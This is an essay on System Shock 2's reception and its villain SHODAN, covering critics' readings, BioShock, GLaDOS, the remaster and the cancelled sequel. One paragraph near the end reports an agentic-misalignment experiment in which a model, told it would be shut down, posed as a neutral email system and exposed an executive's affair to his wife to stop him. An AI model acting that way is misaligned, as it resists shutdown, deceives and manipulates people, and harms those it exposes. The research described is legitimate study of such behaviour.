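Critics praised *System Shock 2*, but it sold poorly. Its Metacritic score is 92 out of 100. PC Zone called it "a sci-fi horror masterpiece", and William Harms of PC Gamer said he had never played a more frightening game. By Irrational's count, it won more than a dozen awards, including seven for game of the year. It was the tenth best-selling PC game in the United States in the month it came out, but it had sold only 58,671 copies by April 2000. Its budget was $1.7 million, or about $29 for each of those copies.

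Early critics mostly praised the game's scares, its sound and the freedom to build a character. PC Gamer's American edition named it the best role-playing game of 1999 and gave it a special award for sound. Reviewers could hardly praise the alliance with SHODAN without revealing who the ally was. But GameSpot's *System Shock 2 Retrospective*, published years later, doesn't mention her either. It credits the horror to isolation, a vulnerable hero, sound effects and careful lighting. In it, Ken Levine recalls that Paul Neurath, the head of Looking Glass, asked him during development whether the game would be scary, and Levine couldn't say.

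### An enemy in the lists, an ally in the essays

SHODAN's fame grew through lists of great villains. By early 2001, GameSpot had named her one of the ten best villains in computer games and admired how she always seems to be one step ahead. IGN's staff wrote in 2006 that each of her insults "actually felt like a slap across the face". In 2008, Hugh Sterbakov of GamePro thought players wanted to kill her more than any other enemy in a game, and The Boston Phoenix ranked her first among video game bosses. GamesRadar+ singled out the player's part in creating her, since the hacker removes her ethical constraints.

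Nearly all of this fits the first game better than the second. On Citadel Station, SHODAN watches through the cameras, taunts the hacker and sends her servants after him. In the sequel, XERXES controls the cameras, and SHODAN spends most of her time helping the player. In *System Shock*, Rock Paper Shotgun's oral history of the first game, Austin Grossman says SHODAN stood for the developers themselves, who placed triggers around the station and used her to comment on whatever the player did. Rob Fermier, a programmer, remembers that the designers wanted players to hate her because she had interfered with them directly, rather than because the story told them to.

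Empire's list is an exception because it praises both versions of her. It commends her presence in Citadel's security system and calls the reveal in the second game her "most magnificent performance".

The alliance is admired mainly by critics writing at greater length. Alex Wiltshire thinks it gives the story "immediacy", and that SHODAN's passive-aggressive manner raises the question of how much choice a player has. Remo compares it to *The Silence of the Lambs*, in which a trainee FBI agent needs the help of one killer, Hannibal Lecter, to catch another, Buffalo Bill. Buffalo Bill is the villain for most of the film, but Lecter is the greater danger, and Remo sees the Many and SHODAN the same way. The soldier is worse off than the trainee, however, because Lecter is in a cell when she consults him and she can leave the building.

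### Whether she is mad

Kieron Gillen's 2009 essay for Rock Paper Shotgun is the fullest reading of SHODAN. It starts by contrasting her with HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Gillen considers HAL a victim because he malfunctioned, whereas SHODAN chose what she became. He calls her a former slave who is making sure she will never be a victim again.

Warren Spector, who produced the first game, reached a similar view while planning a third. He said in 2017 that SHODAN "deserves better" than to be treated as insane, and that the new game would explore her motives and present her as highly intelligent.

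System Shock 2 supports the view that SHODAN is sane. Her lies and orders all serve her own aims. Her worst mistakes, such as insulting the man she is trying to fool, come from pride, and sane people often make similar ones.

The first game fits this reading less well. Greg LoPiccolo took the idea for the glitches that mark SHODAN's mental decline from HAL, whose voice breaks down as an astronaut disconnects him. One of her creators was therefore imitating the character Gillen contrasts her with. The sequel dropped this decline, so the SHODAN who poses as Polito is easier to describe as sane than the one who ruled Citadel.

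### Creator, mother and lover

Gillen also reads SHODAN through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he takes as a warning that people shouldn't play God by creating life. People did this when they made SHODAN, and she did it too when she bred the creatures that became the Many. For him, her desire to be a creator like us sets her apart from the machines in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

Gillen finds the best evidence aboard the Rickenbacker. Just after SHODAN boasts of having remade the soldier, the player turns a corner into the chapel and faces a huge crucifix, upside down because the ship's gravity has been reversed. Gillen thinks the scene is strong because it suggests that the soldier, with SHODAN's implants in his body, is another of her children, exactly like the Many. A member of the Irrational team once told him that Electronic Arts had sent back a note saying the developers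 probably hadn't realised it, but the crucifixes looked a bit satanic.

This part of his reading holds up well, since SHODAN does treat the soldier as something she made and can discard.

More contentiously, Gillen thinks it is easy to see SHODAN as a misogynist portrait, part possessive mother who demands perfect loyalty and part lover who only wants a slave. She gives orders, the player obeys, and she insults him. Gillen compares this to the relationship between a dominatrix and her client. He doesn't think this is a reason to dislike the character, because he believes pulp fiction works by playing on prejudices that people would rather not admit to.

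In the Rock Paper Shotgun oral history, Fermier says the first game's developers tried to keep SHODAN's gender ambiguous, and that this changed completely once they recorded the voice. The original floppy disk release had no speech. Greg Travis, another programmer, remembers overhearing a decision that SHODAN was male and used a female voice "to be creepy or sexist", so that the nagging computer lady would be an act. He seems to be the only one who remembers it. Even if he is right, players never found out, and Gillen argues that what is in a work matters more than whether someone meant to put it there.

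Gillen's case for SHODAN as a mother is stronger than his case for her as a lover. The story itself makes her a mother, because the Many call her one and she is angry at them as a parent is at disobedient children. Seeing her as a lover depends much more on how a listener hears the voice. Gillen hears "theatrical voluptuousness" in a performance that Terri Brosius tried to keep free of emotion. His main example, the speech about a creature "panting and sweating", is addressed to the hacker of the first game. His other evidence is the American advertisement, which marketers created. Many of SHODAN's orders and insults would suit a male tyrant just as well.

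### A voice that people rely on

Amanda Lange, writing in the 2017 book *100 Greatest Video Game Characters*, connects SHODAN with real technology. She observes that people have come to rely on "omnipresent and disembodied voices" to get them through the day, and that they notice computers most when they malfunction. The cracks in SHODAN's voice are a constant reminder of this. Lange sees the player after the reveal as an extension of the machine, a reversal of the usual relationship in which the machine extends what a person can do.

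Lange's description fits, but she places the reversal too late. The soldier has been doing SHODAN's work since her first email, and he only finds out on deck 4. The false Polito is also much closer to the helpful voices Lange has in mind than SHODAN is under her own name. The soldier is never a perfect extension of SHODAN, because he can still walk into the cargo bay when she has told him not to.

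Lange offered SHODAN as a parallel when writing about how people saw artificial intelligence. John Matherly also named Shodan, his search engine for devices connected to the internet, after the character.

Researchers have since documented deception by real AI models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models from several developers control of email at invented companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed the affair to the man's wife in what looked like a routine notice from an impartial email system, reasoning that she might then stop him. Like SHODAN, it hid its interest behind a false role and used accurate information to influence a person. But SHODAN has pursued her own ambition through two games, and she prepares the soldier's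 implants in advance and keeps up her disguise across several decks. The model sent a message within a single test, in which the researchers had set up both its job and the threat to it. SHODAN confesses, and a writer decided what she wanted, while the researchers had to infer the model's motive from its behaviour and written reasoning. They knew of no such case outside experiments.

### BioShock and GLaDOS

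Levine returned to the deceptive guide in *BioShock* (2007), which Irrational set in a ruined city under the sea. A man called Atlas directs the player by radio. Late in the game, the player learns that Atlas is an invention of a criminal named Fontaine, who has been controlling the player's character with a trigger phrase, "would you kindly". Andrew Ryan, the city's founder, demonstrates this control by making the character kill him while the player can only watch.

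In Shacknews' *Ken Levine on BioShock*, Levine himself connects the two games, saying that System Shock 2 had already played with "displaced identity" and that his team wanted to go a step further. In the earlier game, another character is not who she claims to be. In *BioShock*, the hero has a reasonable idea of who he is, but his whole life is a fiction. His situation resembles the draft of System Shock 2 in which the soldier had unknowingly been an undercover agent, though Levine doesn't mention that draft.

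The timing gives the two twists very different effects. Remo points out that *BioShock*'s revelation explains mysteries about the past, while the one in *System Shock 2* comes early and explains none. *BioShock*'s hero obeyed because he had no will of his own, and Levine says the rest of the game is about establishing one. The soldier doesn't have that excuse, because he keeps following SHODAN's orders after he learns the truth. Levine wanted *BioShock* to make players wonder about the agenda of anyone who gives them orders, as players of *System Shock 2* do with SHODAN from deck 4 onward.

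Robb Waters, an artist on the first *System Shock*, says in the Rock Paper Shotgun oral history that *BioShock* could have been *System Shock 3* if the rights had not been in limbo.

The case for SHODAN's influence on GLaDOS, the artificial intelligence who directs and torments the player in Valve's *Portal* (2007), is weaker. IGN's staff think it likely, and Lange finds that many later AI characters closely resemble SHODAN, with humour or some concern for the player added. These are critics' opinions based on resemblance, and two studios could have separately thought of a machine that mocks the person it is guiding.

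### The remaster

Nightdive Studios released a remaster of System Shock 2 for PC in June 2025 and for consoles that July. Nintendo World Report's game page dates the Switch 2 edition to 3 June 2026. According to the Italian site Multiplayer.it, this edition is a free upgrade for owners of the original Switch version and adds more detailed character models, bonus material and cross-platform cooperative play.

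Reviewers of the remaster have generally been kinder to the story than to the rest of the game. Way Too Many Games' *Review* (2025) calls the twist "incredibly effective". The reviewer refuses to spoil it, though it is well known, and so introduces Polito as a fellow survivor and says that the Many acts as "this game's SHODAN". Push Square's reviewer finds the story compelling but some of the systems frustrating. COGconnected's critic, who first played the game in 2025 for *Still a Terrifying, Clunky Classic*, was "immediately grabbed" by it. The opening video shows SHODAN insulting the player, so even a newcomer sees her before Polito's first message.

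The harshest verdict came a year later from the same site, when Jaz Sagoo's *Lost in Time* (COGconnected, 2026) gave the Switch 2 edition 58 out of 100. The review lists strong storytelling among the game's merits but finds that the plot lacks the complexity and nuance of Levine's later work. Its complaints about awkward menus and weightless combat are specific and easy to check. Its judgement on the plot deserves less weight because it misdescribes that plot, saying that SHODAN controls the infected crew and the player has to shut her down. It leaves out the Many, the false Polito and the alliance, which provide most of the nuance.

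### System Shock 3

OtherSide Entertainment, a studio Neurath founded, announced System Shock 3 in 2015, and Spector joined the following year. The story would have begun where the second game ends, with SHODAN in Rebecca's body. Terri Brosius was to play SHODAN again.

Spector says in *'At Least There's a Potential There'* (McFerran, 2026) that the Swedish publisher Starbreeze had agreed to pay less than the game needed. Starbreeze then ran into financial and legal trouble and dropped its outside projects. Spector suspects that almost any publisher would have cancelled the game at that point, and adds, "that's on me." The Chinese company Tencent took over the rights in 2020. "Now, it's been six years, and they've done nothing with it," he says, though he still hopes that Tencent will.

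Spector won't be making System Shock 3. He announced his retirement in August 2026, two months after OtherSide laid off staff and cancelled another of its games (Stefan L, 2026, *Warren Spector is retiring from game development*). The work he and his team did on System Shock 3 is on his hard drive, and he doubts that Tencent would use any of it apart from a trailer.

Gillen would not be sorry if SHODAN never returned. He argued in 2009 that each defeat makes a villain less impressive, while each victory makes a hero more so. He thought SHODAN's second attempt at godhood had some dignity because she started it with almost nothing, but that a third failure would make her "just another loser".
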